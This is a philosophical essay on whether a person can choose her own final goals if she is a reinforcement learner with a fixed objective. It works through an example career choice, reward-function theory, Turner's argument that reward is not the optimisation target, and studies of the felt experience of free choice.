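# Choosing one's own goals under a fixed objective: can the experience and the model both be right?

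## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

People sometimes decide what to devote their lives to, such as a profession, a religion or a child. Someone making such a decision usually feels that several lives are open to her and that the choice is hers. Often she also feels that she is deciding what to care about, not only how to get what she already wanted. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the decision to have a baby as an example of this, because it involves a radical change in what a person finds rewarding.

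A common model of learning seems to leave no room for that last feeling. In reinforcement learning, a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers use this model to describe animals and people as well as to build machines. The learner's beliefs, habits and plans all change with experience, but the standard for its success stays fixed, and the learner did not choose it. If people learn this way, then a woman who gives her life to music has found what seems to her a good way to meet a standard she did not choose.

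The model calls into question our freedom to choose our goals, not our freedom in everyday actions. A person is free, in the ordinary sense, to raise her arm or leave it down if nothing forces her to raise it, and *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point even for an algorithm whose goal is to maximise reward. Whether the model actually undermines freedom over goals depends on how it works.

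### How a learning agent works

The model starts with an agent and its environment. The agent is whatever learns and decides. The environment is everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will. As Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, this can include parts of the agent's own body. At each step the agent is in some situation, its *state*, and takes an *action*. It then finds itself in a new state and receives a single number, the *reward signal*. The *reward function* is the rule that determines how much reward each state or action yields. By convention this rule is part of the environment, even if it is computed inside the agent's skull, because it defines the task and the agent cannot change it at will.

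The standard mathematical description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. An action can be as small as applying a voltage to the motor of a robot arm or as large as deciding to go to graduate school.

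A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting in each situation. To say that one policy is better than another requires a score, and the usual score is the discounted sum of future reward, or *discounted return*:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the reward at the present step, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1, and it sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away has 90% of its full weight and a reward two steps away has 81%. Because what happens depends partly on chance, the agent tries to maximise the *expected* return, which is the average return over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. This expected return is the agent's *objective*.

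The agent cannot look up the expected return of a situation, so it learns an estimate, called its *value function*. Reward and value can differ greatly. In Haas's example, drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

The agent learns largely by correcting these estimates. Haas illustrates one method, temporal-difference learning, with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday she puts it at 60%. She can learn from this before Saturday, because Tuesday's forecast already gives her a reason to predict a lower chance the next time conditions look like Monday's. An agent using this method shifts each estimate of future reward towards the reward it then receives combined with the estimate it makes one step later. Better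 estimates then lead to a better policy, but the agent never adjusts the reward function or the discount factor.

Such a model could cover all of human purpose if the *reward hypothesis* is true. This hypothesis, which Haas quotes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, is that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. It is true only of goals that meet certain formal conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) summarise these conditions in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, but also observe that the field often presupposes the hypothesis.

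### Mara's choice

Mara is a young woman who must choose between medicine and music. In the model of her choice, each step is one year and every outcome is certain. Medicine gives her a reward of 0 in each of two years of training, then 10 a year forever. Music gives her 7 a year forever, starting in the first year. The discount factor is 0.9, and the first year's reward is not discounted.

Each reward is whatever Mara's reward function yields in a year of that life, not a salary. It might track pleasure or pride, or some quantity she is never aware of.

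The weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … form a geometric series that adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so music, with a reward of 7 every year, is worth 7 × 10 = 70. Medicine gives a reward of 10 every year after training, which is worth 10 × 10 = 100 when training ends. Mara is two years from that point, and the training years add nothing, so medicine is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 to her now.

| Year | Weight | Medicine: weighted reward | Music: weighted reward |
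| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 5.67 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 7.29 | 5.10 |
| 5 and after | falling by a tenth each year | 65.61 | 45.93 |
| Total | | 81 | 70 |

An agent with this objective and these expectations chooses medicine. It has to be fairly patient, because the running total for music stays ahead until the tenth year. With a discount factor of 0.8 it would choose music, which would total 35 against 32 for medicine. The discount factor is therefore as much a part of the objective as the rewards are.

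Now suppose Mara at first underrates a doctor's life and expects only 8 a year from it. Medicine then seems worth 0.81 × 80 = 64.8, less than the 70 of music, so she sets out to become a musician. After a summer working in a hospital, she corrects her estimate to 10 and applies to medical school. This might well feel to her like discovering a vocation. In the model, her belief and her plan have changed, but the rule that scores her plans has not. A *fixed-objective model* is any account in which beliefs, habits and plans change but the objective does not.

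### Goals, final goals and the objective

Writers on reinforcement learning often use one word for two things that need separate names in Mara's case. A *goal* is something a person or agent sets out to achieve, such as becoming a doctor. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use the example of running the Boston marathon. Someone with this goal devises a training regimen, eats well and turns up at the starting line, and she changes her routine if she learns of something that works better. But writers on reinforcement learning also call maximising reward the agent's goal, and Abel and Ho note that goals are typically taken as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for the sum that came to 81 and 70, but poor for becoming a doctor, which Mara took up as a goal after one summer and could drop after another. *Objective* is the better word for the sum, which she need not have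 in mind at all, whereas a goal is something she can name and plan for.

Goals also differ in why people pursue them. Most are means to something else, as when the marathon runner keeps to her diet for the sake of the race. A *final goal* is one that a person pursues for its own sake, though it may also be a means to something else. Music can be a final goal for a musician who is also glad of the fees, as long as she plays for the sake of playing too.

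### Four claims that cannot all be true

The conflict between the experience of choosing and the fixed-objective model comes down to four claims. Each has something to be said for it.

1. People sometimes choose what to pursue for its own sake.
2. A learning agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its objective best.
3. People are learning agents whose objective is fixed.
4. What is chosen because it serves a fixed objective is only a means to it.

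The experience itself supports claim 1, and so do the odd goals that people take up. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who in 2014 held the record for the most pubs visited, at 46,495. Masters pursued this goal doggedly, though no practical need dictated it. Such cases show that people adopt goals that nothing outside them requires, but not that those goals are final, since Masters may have visited the pubs for fame or because he enjoyed beer.

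Claim 2 is close to a definition of choice within the model. It also covers exploration. An agent that only ever took the option it currently rated highest would never find out about the others, so learners must sometimes try actions that look second-best. They explore because what they find out can raise their later reward, and trials made for that reason still serve the objective.

Claim 3 depends the most on empirical evidence, and that evidence is uneven. Haas reports that work in the mid-1990s found a close match between the firing of dopamine neurons and temporal-difference learning, and that many later studies of attention and decision-making built on that result. This is good evidence that the brain does something like reinforcement learning, but it falls far short of showing that people choose careers that way. Haas herself assumes only that animal minds implement reinforcement learning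 to some degree. The 2021 article *Reward is enough* went much further, with the hypothesis that maximising reward suffices to produce most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. The basic question of how to interpret reward is still open. The organisers of UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, held in May 2026, listed it among the field's underexamined commitments. In a talk there, *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked what in a human being the reward function corresponds to, if anything.

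Claim 3 also draws support from the idea that nobody picks her own objective. In artificial intelligence, an engineer writes the reward function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reports that researchers ultimately trace an animal's reward function to evolution. Some theories derive reward from the body's need to keep its vital variables within safe bounds, but they still rely on evolution to explain where the bounds came from. Haas, however, describes a proposal by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that humans also develop cognitive set points, so that reward depends partly on how far a person is from goals she has defined for herself, such as getting married. If they are right, something that looks like Mara's reward function may shift with her own decisions, and claim 3 will need a more exact definition of "fixed".

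Claim 4 is appealing because of cases like the coffee. Someone who grinds beans because it leads to coffee treats the grinding as a means, and someone who picks a career because it leads to reward seems to treat the career the same way. But the comparison is imperfect, because playing music may be more like drinking the coffee than grinding the beans, and it is not obvious that a rewarding activity is merely a means to the reward it yields. The claim draws on David Hume's view that reason is the servant of desire, a view that has had many critics.

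To derive the contradiction, suppose Mara has chosen to pursue music for its own sake, as claim 1 allows. By claim 3, she is a learning agent with a fixed objective, so by claim 2, she chose music because she expected it, perhaps wrongly, to serve that objective better than medicine would. Then, by claim 4, music is only a means to the objective. But a person who pursues something for its own sake does not pursue it only as a means, so music both is and is not only a means for her.

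The argument would be the same if Mara had chosen medicine. The problem is that, in the model, the expected score explains whichever career she enters, even if that career is right for her.

The conclusion still follows if music is itself Mara's objective. She could then pursue music for its own sake, but claim 1 is about choosing, and she did not choose a fixed objective. In the model, the objective is the only thing an agent pursues for no further reason, and because it is fixed, the agent cannot choose it. The derivation also depends on reading claim 2 as an explanation of why an agent chooses as it does. If claim 2 meant only that an agent's choices happen to match its objective, claim 4 would not apply.

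Any three of the claims are consistent, but all four together are not, so a reconciliation has to give up or reinterpret at least one. If claim 1 is false, people only ever choose means, even if it seems otherwise to them. Someone who rejects claim 2 has to find choices that the objective does not settle, and someone who rejects claim 3 has to say what can change in a person besides beliefs and plans. Someone who rejects claim 4 holds that Mara can love music for itself even though she came to love it because music serves her objective.

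### What a reconciliation must do

A proposed reconciliation has to meet three conditions, because it is easy to remove the contradiction by answering a different question. The first is that it must leave the objective fixed and say in what sense it is fixed. Suppose Mara's years at the piano change her reward function, so that a year of music comes to yield 12 instead of 7. That may be true of people, but it accounts for her experience by abandoning the model, unless something else that can reasonably be called the objective stays the same throughout. Anyone defending this account has to say what that is.

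It must also keep the main content of the experience. It seems to Mara that both lives are open, that the choice is up to her, and that she can take up music for its own sake. An account that treats all of this as an illusion, a feeling that accompanies a calculation already finished, might explain why she has the experience without showing that the experience is right. An account can give up minor parts of the experience, since few people would feel cheated to learn that their upbringing had influenced them more than they had thought.

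Finally, a reconciliation must not succeed by redefining either side. If "free choice" meant any output of a decision procedure, a thermostat would choose freely, and calling Mara's choice free would tell her nothing about herself. The objective can be redefined in a similar way. For any life, one can write down afterwards a reward function that gives 1 for each thing the person did and 0 for everything else. Under that function, Mara always maximised a fixed objective. But if she had taken the other career, another such function would have fitted her just as well. Such an objective therefore does not explain why she chose as she did, and it never conflicted with her belief that the choice was hers.

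## Saying exactly what is held fixed

Claim 3 is that people are learning agents whose objective is fixed. People who accept some version of it don't all mean the same thing by "objective", and Mara's problem depends on which meaning they have in mind. The objective could be the numbers she receives, the rule that produces them, the quantity by which she compares one life with another, or the score that an outside process used to shape her.

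### Four meanings of "fixed"

If the *reward signal* is fixed, the same event always produces the same number, so a glass of water is worth as much to Mara after a long drink as after a long run. This is false of people and animals. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) distinguishes a reward, an object or event such as a drink, from a reward signal, which the animal's nervous system produces. The signal can depend on the state of the body as well as on the drink.

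A fixed *reward function* allows for this. A single rule can yield 3 for water when Mara is thirsty and 0 when she is not, and it can stay the same all her life while the signal goes up and down.

A fixed *target of optimisation* is the quantity an agent uses to compare its options when it decides. De Font-Reaulx points out that in a standard MDP the agent both learns from reward and aims at it. These two roles can be separated, and on his account reward signals are only evidence about the target.

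A fixed *training criterion* is the score that some process uses to shape the agent. The agent need not know or care about this score. Barto describes computer experiments in which Satinder Singh and colleagues searched for good reward functions, judging each by a separate measure of the evolutionary fitness of the agents that learned from it. A function that also rewarded generally useful behaviour, such as exploration, could produce fitter agents than one that rewarded only behaviour tied directly to survival and reproduction. An agent with such a function explores because exploring is rewarding, even though fitness was the criterion for choosing the function.

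The contradiction in the previous section arises only if Mara chooses music *because* she expects it to serve her objective. The four meanings therefore have very different consequences.

| What is fixed | What can still change | Does the contradiction follow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward signal for each event | Beliefs and plans | Only if she also aims at reward, and the premise is false of people |
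| Reward function | Signals, value estimates, plans | Only if she also aims at the rewards it yields |
| Target of optimisation | Beliefs, plans, sometimes rewards | Yes |
| Training criterion | Possibly everything she wants | No, because she need not aim at the criterion |

### Does training produce agents that want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Such an agent would rather have the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward.

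His argument starts from what reward does in one family of algorithms, called policy-gradient methods. In a very simple version, each action has a strength, and the agent is more likely to choose a stronger action. Suppose that Mara, as a child, is equally likely to spend a free afternoon playing the piano or reading a biology book. She plays one afternoon and receives a reward of 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the strength of playing rises by 0.1 × 7 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.35, and the strength of reading falls by the same amount. The gap between them is now 0.7, and the standard formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.7), or about 67%, that she plays next time.

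The reward determined how much her tendencies changed. She did not consider it when she sat down, and she need not consider it next time. Turner argues more generally that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it. If someone goes out for pizza because her friends will be there and the shop is close, the reward strengthens those thoughts. She would come to care more about reward itself if she had gone because she expected the pizza to be rewarding.

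Turner argues that although training favours agents that collect a lot of reward, it need not favour agents that want reward, because it favours anything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If an agent receives reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their overriding aim. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but he argues that this guarantee depends on a kind of exploration that no real agent could survive. If the guarantee held for people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force them to travel there and take it.

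Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer gwern argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The agent in Mara's original example supports gwern's view, because it picks the career with the larger expected total and so aims at reward in a fairly plain sense. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explains that many theories in cognitive science assume people decide this way at least some of the time. They seem more likely to do so when choosing a career than when going to a pizza shop. Turner thinks his main lessons also apply to planning agents, but he grants that an agent's design will affect which values it develops.

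A reader who replied to the essay agreed that learned policies probably do not purely optimise anything, but doubted the specific departures from reward-seeking that Turner described. If people do not purely optimise anything either, they have no fixed target, and claim 3 is false when "objective" means a target. Turner's own evidence about people is mixed. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This suggests that people often want something closer to reward than to pizza, but it does not refute him, because he also doubts that pleasure is the same as the signal that drives learning.

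I take the argument to establish that a fixed training criterion does not imply a fixed target.

It does not show that people have no fixed target. If it does fit Mara, she plays music for its own sake because past rewards made her want to, though she had no say in those rewards.

### How wants change under an unchanged function

People's wants change from hour to hour and over decades. A defender of the fixed reward function can explain this by changes in a person's body, learned expectations, or skills.

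Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's homeostatic model deals with the body. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe this kind of model and extend it. The body has a *set point*, a desired level of water, warmth and so on, and reward is the fall in distance from it:

reward = distance before − distance after

If Mara is 5 units short of water and a drink leaves her 2 units short, the drink yields 5 − 2 = 3. If she is already at her set point, the same drink yields zero, or a negative amount if it takes her past the set point.

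When she has several needs, the model also explains why she wants one thing more than another. Suppose she is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Her distance from the set point is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Three units of water would reduce it to √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, for a reward of 1.84. Three units of food would reduce it to 4, for a reward of 1. She therefore wants water more, and would want food more if the shortages were reversed. She also can't gain by making herself thirsty to enjoy a drink, because letting the gap grow by 3 yields −3 and closing it a step later yields only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

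Experiments on rats support a role for bodily state but give conflicting evidence about how directly it acts. In one that Barto describes, rats that had learned to run for food while hungry slowed down at once when tested well fed. In another, which Rigoli describes, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry pressed as often when full as hungry rats did, as long as no food came. They stopped only after eating the food while full, so they apparently had to learn that it was worth less to them in that state.

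Learned value estimates change wants in a different way. A common rule for such learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is the learning rate. If a tone regularly comes before food worth 10 and α is 0.5, the value of the tone rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Barto explains that in some algorithms a rise in predicted reward acts as a reward itself, so an agent can learn to seek out whatever raises its predictions. Mara might in this way come to want applause or good marks even if her reward function yields nothing for either.

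In their 1977 paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker assumed that basic preferences are stable over time and similar from person to person. In their account, people ultimately want things such as the appreciation of music, which they produce from goods, time and skill, rather than concert tickets or records. Listening to music builds up the skill, so a later hour of listening produces more appreciation than an earlier one. Someone may therefore spend more and more time on music because she gets more appreciation from each hour, without caring more about appreciation than she did before.

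Suppose evenings at the piano give Mara 1 unit of appreciation in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in every later year, while evenings at the cinema always give her 2 a year. She gets more from films at first and more from the piano by the third year, though a unit of appreciation counts the same throughout. With a discount factor of 0.9, the piano is worth 1 + 1.8 + 24.3 = 27.1 in total and the cinema is worth 20, so a beginner who knew this would choose the piano despite getting less from it in the first year.

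This also answers a worry from the previous section, that years at the piano might raise Mara's reward for a year of music from 7 to 12. If her skill is part of her state, the same reward function can give 7 for a year of music when she has little skill and 12 when she has a lot.

But the same answer is available for any change in anyone. If moods, memories and convictions all belong to the state, no change of heart will ever count as a change in the reward function. Juechems and Summerfield object that, while one might treat hunger as part of the learner's environment, it is harder to treat a vegetarian's moral attitude that way, although it affects how much she values a hamburger. They propose cognitive set points for things like financial stability and moral worth. The fixed rule is then that closing the gap between one's current state and a set point is rewarding, but the gaps depend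 partly on the person. This comes close to letting an agent select its own reward function.

### What a fixed reward function rules out

If the state can include anything, it is unclear whether having a fixed reward function excludes any way of living. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must be like for a reward function to represent them. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries between histories. The ranking has to meet five conditions, given here with law as a third career for Mara:

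- *Completeness*: for any two lives, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers medicine to music and music to law, she prefers medicine to law.
- *Independence*: if she prefers medicine to music, she also prefers a coin toss between medicine and law to a coin toss between music and law.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks medicine first, music second and law third, then some lottery between medicine and law is exactly as good to her as music.
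- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by the discount factor for that step, and does nothing else to the comparison.

Medicine was worth 81 to Mara and music 70, a difference of 11. Under the last condition, if she takes a gap year before starting either career, the difference must shrink to 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, whatever happens in that year. If her dying grandmother spends the year asking her to keep up her music, and this reverses her preference, her ranking violates the condition.

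Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all five conditions exactly when there are a reward function and a discount factor, which may vary from step to step, such that

value of a history = reward for its first step + discount factor × value of the rest

The reward here is *Markov*, which means it depends only on the most recent step. Without the fifth condition, one can still define the reward for each step as how much that step raises the value of the whole history so far. That would accommodate the grandmother. But Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward generally requires remembering the entire past, which may be impossible for any limited agent.

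A 2021 paper by David Abel and others, which Bowling and colleagues discuss, started from behaviour instead. It treated a goal as a ranking of policies and gave examples of rankings that no Markov reward function can express. For example, suppose Mara wants to practise the same instrument on weekdays and at weekends, but does not care whether it is the piano or the violin. Let the piano contribute p₁ to her total reward on weekdays and p₂ at weekends, and let the violin contribute v₁ and v₂. The two consistent plans are worth p₁ + p₂ and v₁ + v₂, and the two mixed plans are worth p₁ + v₂ and v₁ + p₂. The consistent plans have the same combined worth as the mixed plans, so they cannot both beat the mixed ones. A Markov reward function can express her preference if her state includes the instrument she played last.

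What a reward function can express therefore depends on how someone divides the world into states. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that in open-ended decisions people make this division themselves, and that some of their values lie in how they do it. She imagines Masha, an atheist raised in a religious Jewish household, who still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Masha might choose a different lunch if she asked whether to have something spicy. Likewise, with the same reward function, Mara might choose one career if she asks "medicine or music?" and another if she asks "stay near my family or leave?"

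In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question whether all goals meet the five conditions. The completeness condition excludes values that cannot be compared, and some philosophers think happiness and justice are such values. If Mara neither prefers one career nor finds them equally good, no reward function represents her preferences. Abel and colleagues conclude that researchers should know what reward leaves out and consider other ways of describing goals, not that they should give up reward. They also criticise the habit of treating learning as a search that ends with a solution, but an agent that never stops adapting can still have a fixed objective.

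A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais gives another reason to doubt independence. In a common version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is the value of each outcome, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and the second implies that it is smaller.

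Once the outcomes and states are settled in advance, the claim that someone has a fixed reward function can be false. One can reconcile it with the Allais paradox by treating winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million as a worse outcome than just winning nothing. This may be reasonable, since people do feel regret. But if we can add a distinction whenever a choice doesn't fit, we can make the claim agree with anything a person does.

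At that point the claim is no better than a reward function written after the fact to fit Mara's choices. It would be true whatever life she chose and whatever her reasons, so it cannot show that she was unable to choose music for its own sake.

The claim can also say something substantive about how she decides. Perhaps her brain estimates future rewards and compares the totals. That would be a real fact about her even if every possible choice were consistent with some reward function, and it could conflict with her experience. But finding a function that fits her choices is very weak evidence that her brain works this way. Better evidence would come from studying the brain, or from experiments that specify the rewards beforehand and then predict what people do.

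### Are human reward functions innate or acquired?

Some of what people find rewarding is almost certainly innate. Food and pain are the obvious cases, and Rigoli adds social motives and perhaps curiosity, since very young children seek company, cooperation and novelty even when these bring no other benefit. Barto reports two reasons why psychologists stopped believing that animals learn to explore because exploring leads to food. Children explore too soon after birth to have learned it that way, and the chance to explore stays rewarding when it is no longer paired with food, whereas a learned reward would fade.

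Rigoli argues that people also acquire new ends, and his best animal evidence is a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water undesirable by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats ill. When the rats could press a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it anyway. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the cue for itself and that it had entered their reward function.

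A defender of the fixed function can reply that the rats may have been acting on an outdated estimate. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a cue that has reached a value of 8.75 keeps it until the rat meets the cue again and finds that nothing good follows. Rigoli considers the objection that stored estimates by definition do not belong in a reward function, and rejects it as too strict. Acquired rewards lose their pull when nothing good follows them for long enough, which seems to favour the estimate reading. But in related experiments, responses that had disappeared came back in a new setting, and nobody has established whether the same is true of acquired rewards.

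His evidence from children is harder to explain away. In a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek, children aged three to five did no better at a task when they received a plastic disc for correct answers. After they watched other children receive the discs, the discs improved their performance on a new task, although nobody had paired the discs with anything else they wanted. Rigoli argues that children infer what others want and adopt it as an end of their own. The discs might instead have come to stand for something social, such as being treated like the other children, and Rigoli acknowledges that few studies have isolated this kind of learning.

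Other work makes a wholly innate reward function look doubtful. Ainslie (2024) holds that the reward process is more plastic than researchers generally recognise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that the reward functions people specify, or that machines learn from people, often mix final goals with means to them. If human reward functions also mix the two, a high reward for money would not show that money is a final goal.

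The evidence therefore counts against a reward function that is complete at birth, but it does not show that Mara chose her goals. If she came to love music by imitating a teacher, or because she was praised for playing, she acquired a goal without choosing it. Rigoli also cites research suggesting that people form most of their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them. Her reward function could therefore come from experience and still be fixed by the time she decides on a career, which is enough to produce the contradiction.

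### How to tell which meaning an author uses

Authors rarely say which kind of fixity they have in mind. These questions usually settle it:

1. Can the same drink be worth more to a thirsty person than to a sated one? An author who agrees is not talking about a fixed reward signal.
2. Does the agent use the fixed quantity when it decides, or did the quantity only shape the agent beforehand? If the agent uses it, it is a target of optimisation. If it only shaped the agent, it is a training criterion.
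3. What belongs to the state? If skills, moods and convictions all do, ask what would count as a change in the reward function. If nothing would, the claim excludes nothing.
4. Is the agent supposed to calculate expected reward, or only to behave as if it did? Only the claim about calculation explains a choice.
5. How long does the quantity stay fixed? A reward function that is constant while Mara decides may still have changed several times since she was born.

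## Saying what the experience of choosing contains, and what could produce it

Mara believes that the choice between medicine and music is hers. Like the word "fixed", this belief can mean several things, and some of them could be true while others are false. In the weeks when she is still undecided, her experience has at least four parts:

1. *Several goals are open.* She can take up medicine or music.
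2. *Nothing already in her settles the matter.* Her present wants and character do not determine which she will choose.
3. *She settles it.* The decision comes from her and does not merely happen to her.
4. *She could revise it later.* If she takes up medicine, she can still come back to music.

Both careers remain options under a fixed objective, and an agent that plans has to work out what each is worth.

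The model conflicts most with the feeling that nothing already in her settles the choice. If her objective is a fixed target and she values the two lives at 81 and 70, she will choose medicine. But the objective alone does not settle the choice, since the same objective favoured music before her summer in the hospital. At the start of those weeks, her wants and beliefs may therefore favour a career that she ends up rejecting. She does have, from the beginning, the standard by which she will judge whatever she learns.

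Whether she settles the matter depends on what counts as her. If her weighing of the two lives is part of her, then she does settle it, because a different weighing would have led to a different career. If she must be something separate from her wants, beliefs and reasoning, the model does not include her.

She can also revise her goal, but not the objective. This matters if she feels free to revise the objective too, as people seem to when they feel they are deciding what to care about.

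Most research on these experiences concerns a different threat to freedom, *determinism*, which is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later, including every decision. An agent could have a fixed objective even if determinism is false, and a person's objective could change many times even if it is true. The research therefore bears on Mara's problem only indirectly.

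### What people mean by "I could have chosen otherwise"

*Compatibilists* think people could have free will even if determinism were true, and *incompatibilists* deny this. The two sides also give different descriptions of what choosing feels like. John Searle, whose description suits incompatibilists, wrote that we sense we could be doing something else with all other conditions the same. John Stuart Mill, a compatibilist, wrote that when we imagine having acted otherwise, we always imagine that something was different beforehand, such as that we had a stronger desire or knew a fact we had not known.

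Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) observed in *The Phenomenology of Free Will* that philosophers tended to examine their own experience and assume that everyone else's was the same. They asked 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied free will to imagine having made a tough decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". The students then picked the statement that best described what they meant. Most (62%) meant that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Another 35% meant they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3% chose neither statement.

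Mara can agree with the majority even if her objective is fixed. Without the summer in the hospital she would have stayed with music, and her objective would have been the same. An agent could even satisfy the minority's description if it chose at random between two options of equal value. But people who say they chose what to live for probably don't mean that they chose at random.

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, criticised this survey for asking about remembered or imagined decisions without checking that people had felt able to choose otherwise at the time. They also objected that it asked about difficult decisions, where "I could not have done otherwise" may express commitment. When Martin Luther reportedly said "Here I stand. I can do no other", he may still have thought it was up to him whether to renounce his writings.

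In their own three studies, Deery and colleagues recruited people online and gave them a simple choice, imagined or real. Nearly everyone agreed that it felt as if they could choose either option. Those who agreed then read an explanation of determinism, under the name "causal completeness", and answered questions that checked their understanding. People who got a question wrong received a correction and a second try. Those who passed then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that their experience conflicted with determinism. A rating above 4 counted as agreement.

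| What people considered | Number of people | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering a sled left or right (imagined) | 27 | 4.93 |
| Having steered a sled years ago (imagined) | 45 | 5.24 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities (imagined) | 35 | 5.60 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities (real) | 37 | 5.78 |
| Giving 50 cents to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity (real) | 40 | 5.85 |
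| Pressing one of two buttons, one of which paid a bonus (real) | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button paid the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

All of these averages differed significantly from the midpoint. The last row comes from a group who rated whether their ignorance about the buttons conflicted with determinism, and they mostly thought it did not. Deery and colleagues conclude that people experience their options as really open, not just open as far as they know.

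In *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, Honma and Inarimori (2025) raise doubts about these studies. People who have just learned about determinism may apply a stricter standard to their experience than they usually would. Some may also have passed the true-or-false questions without understanding determinism. In a later experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, about 95% of one group who had passed a basic test still confused determinism with fatalism in at least one answer. About the same share of another group confused determinism with the idea that beliefs and desires have no effect on what people do.

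Their third doubt is that the study's questions did not cover the relevant kind of uncertainty. Philosophers who think that openness is a matter of what we know mean that a person is unsure which button she will press, not which button pays.

This last doubt seems to me the most serious, because it removes the main evidence that people feel something more than uncertainty about their own decision. The other results still provide some evidence, since nearly everyone in these studies felt able to choose either option, and many thought determinism would make that feeling mistaken. But the studies asked only about the idea that a decision had to happen, given the beginning of the universe. People may react differently to hearing that they will judge their options by a standard they did not pick.

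### Which choices feel free

Most of the evidence suggests that people feel less free when their options are evenly balanced. We would expect the opposite if people felt free because nothing had yet settled their choice. Nahmias and colleagues describe a 1927 study in which Honoria Wells and five other trained observers repeatedly chose between two liquids whose tastes they had learned, and reported everything they noticed while choosing. When the two were almost equally attractive or unpleasant, the observers reported discomfort and less control, and one described "a great feeling of impotence".

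In surveys that Malcolm Westcott published in 1988, people rated how free they felt in seven kinds of situation. Taking steps towards a long-term goal was among the highest rated, and deciding between two important and apparently equal options was the lowest. *The experience of freedom in decisions* (Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister, 2015) reports six experiments on whether felt freedom depends on features of the process of choosing, as philosophical accounts of free will suggest, or on the good outcomes that people expect or get. The results strongly favoured outcomes. According to Research Outreach, which summarises research for general readers, Lau and his colleagues also found that people did not feel free when a decision was conflicted, uncertain or effortful.

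Erik Rehn's proposal in *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* implies something quite different. Rehn argues that what we ordinarily call freedom corresponds to how evenly an agent values its options. To measure this, he first turns the estimated values into probabilities:

P(option) = e^(value of option) / sum of e^(value) over all options

He then takes the entropy of these probabilities, which measures in bits how uncertain the choice would be if the agent chose at random according to them:

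freedom = −sum of P × log₂ P over all options

Two equally valued options give 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If one option has a probability of 99%, the two give about 0.08 bits. This fits one of Rehn's examples, in which a stranger threatens to push you off a cliff unless you raise your arm. You have little freedom there because one option is so much worse than the other.

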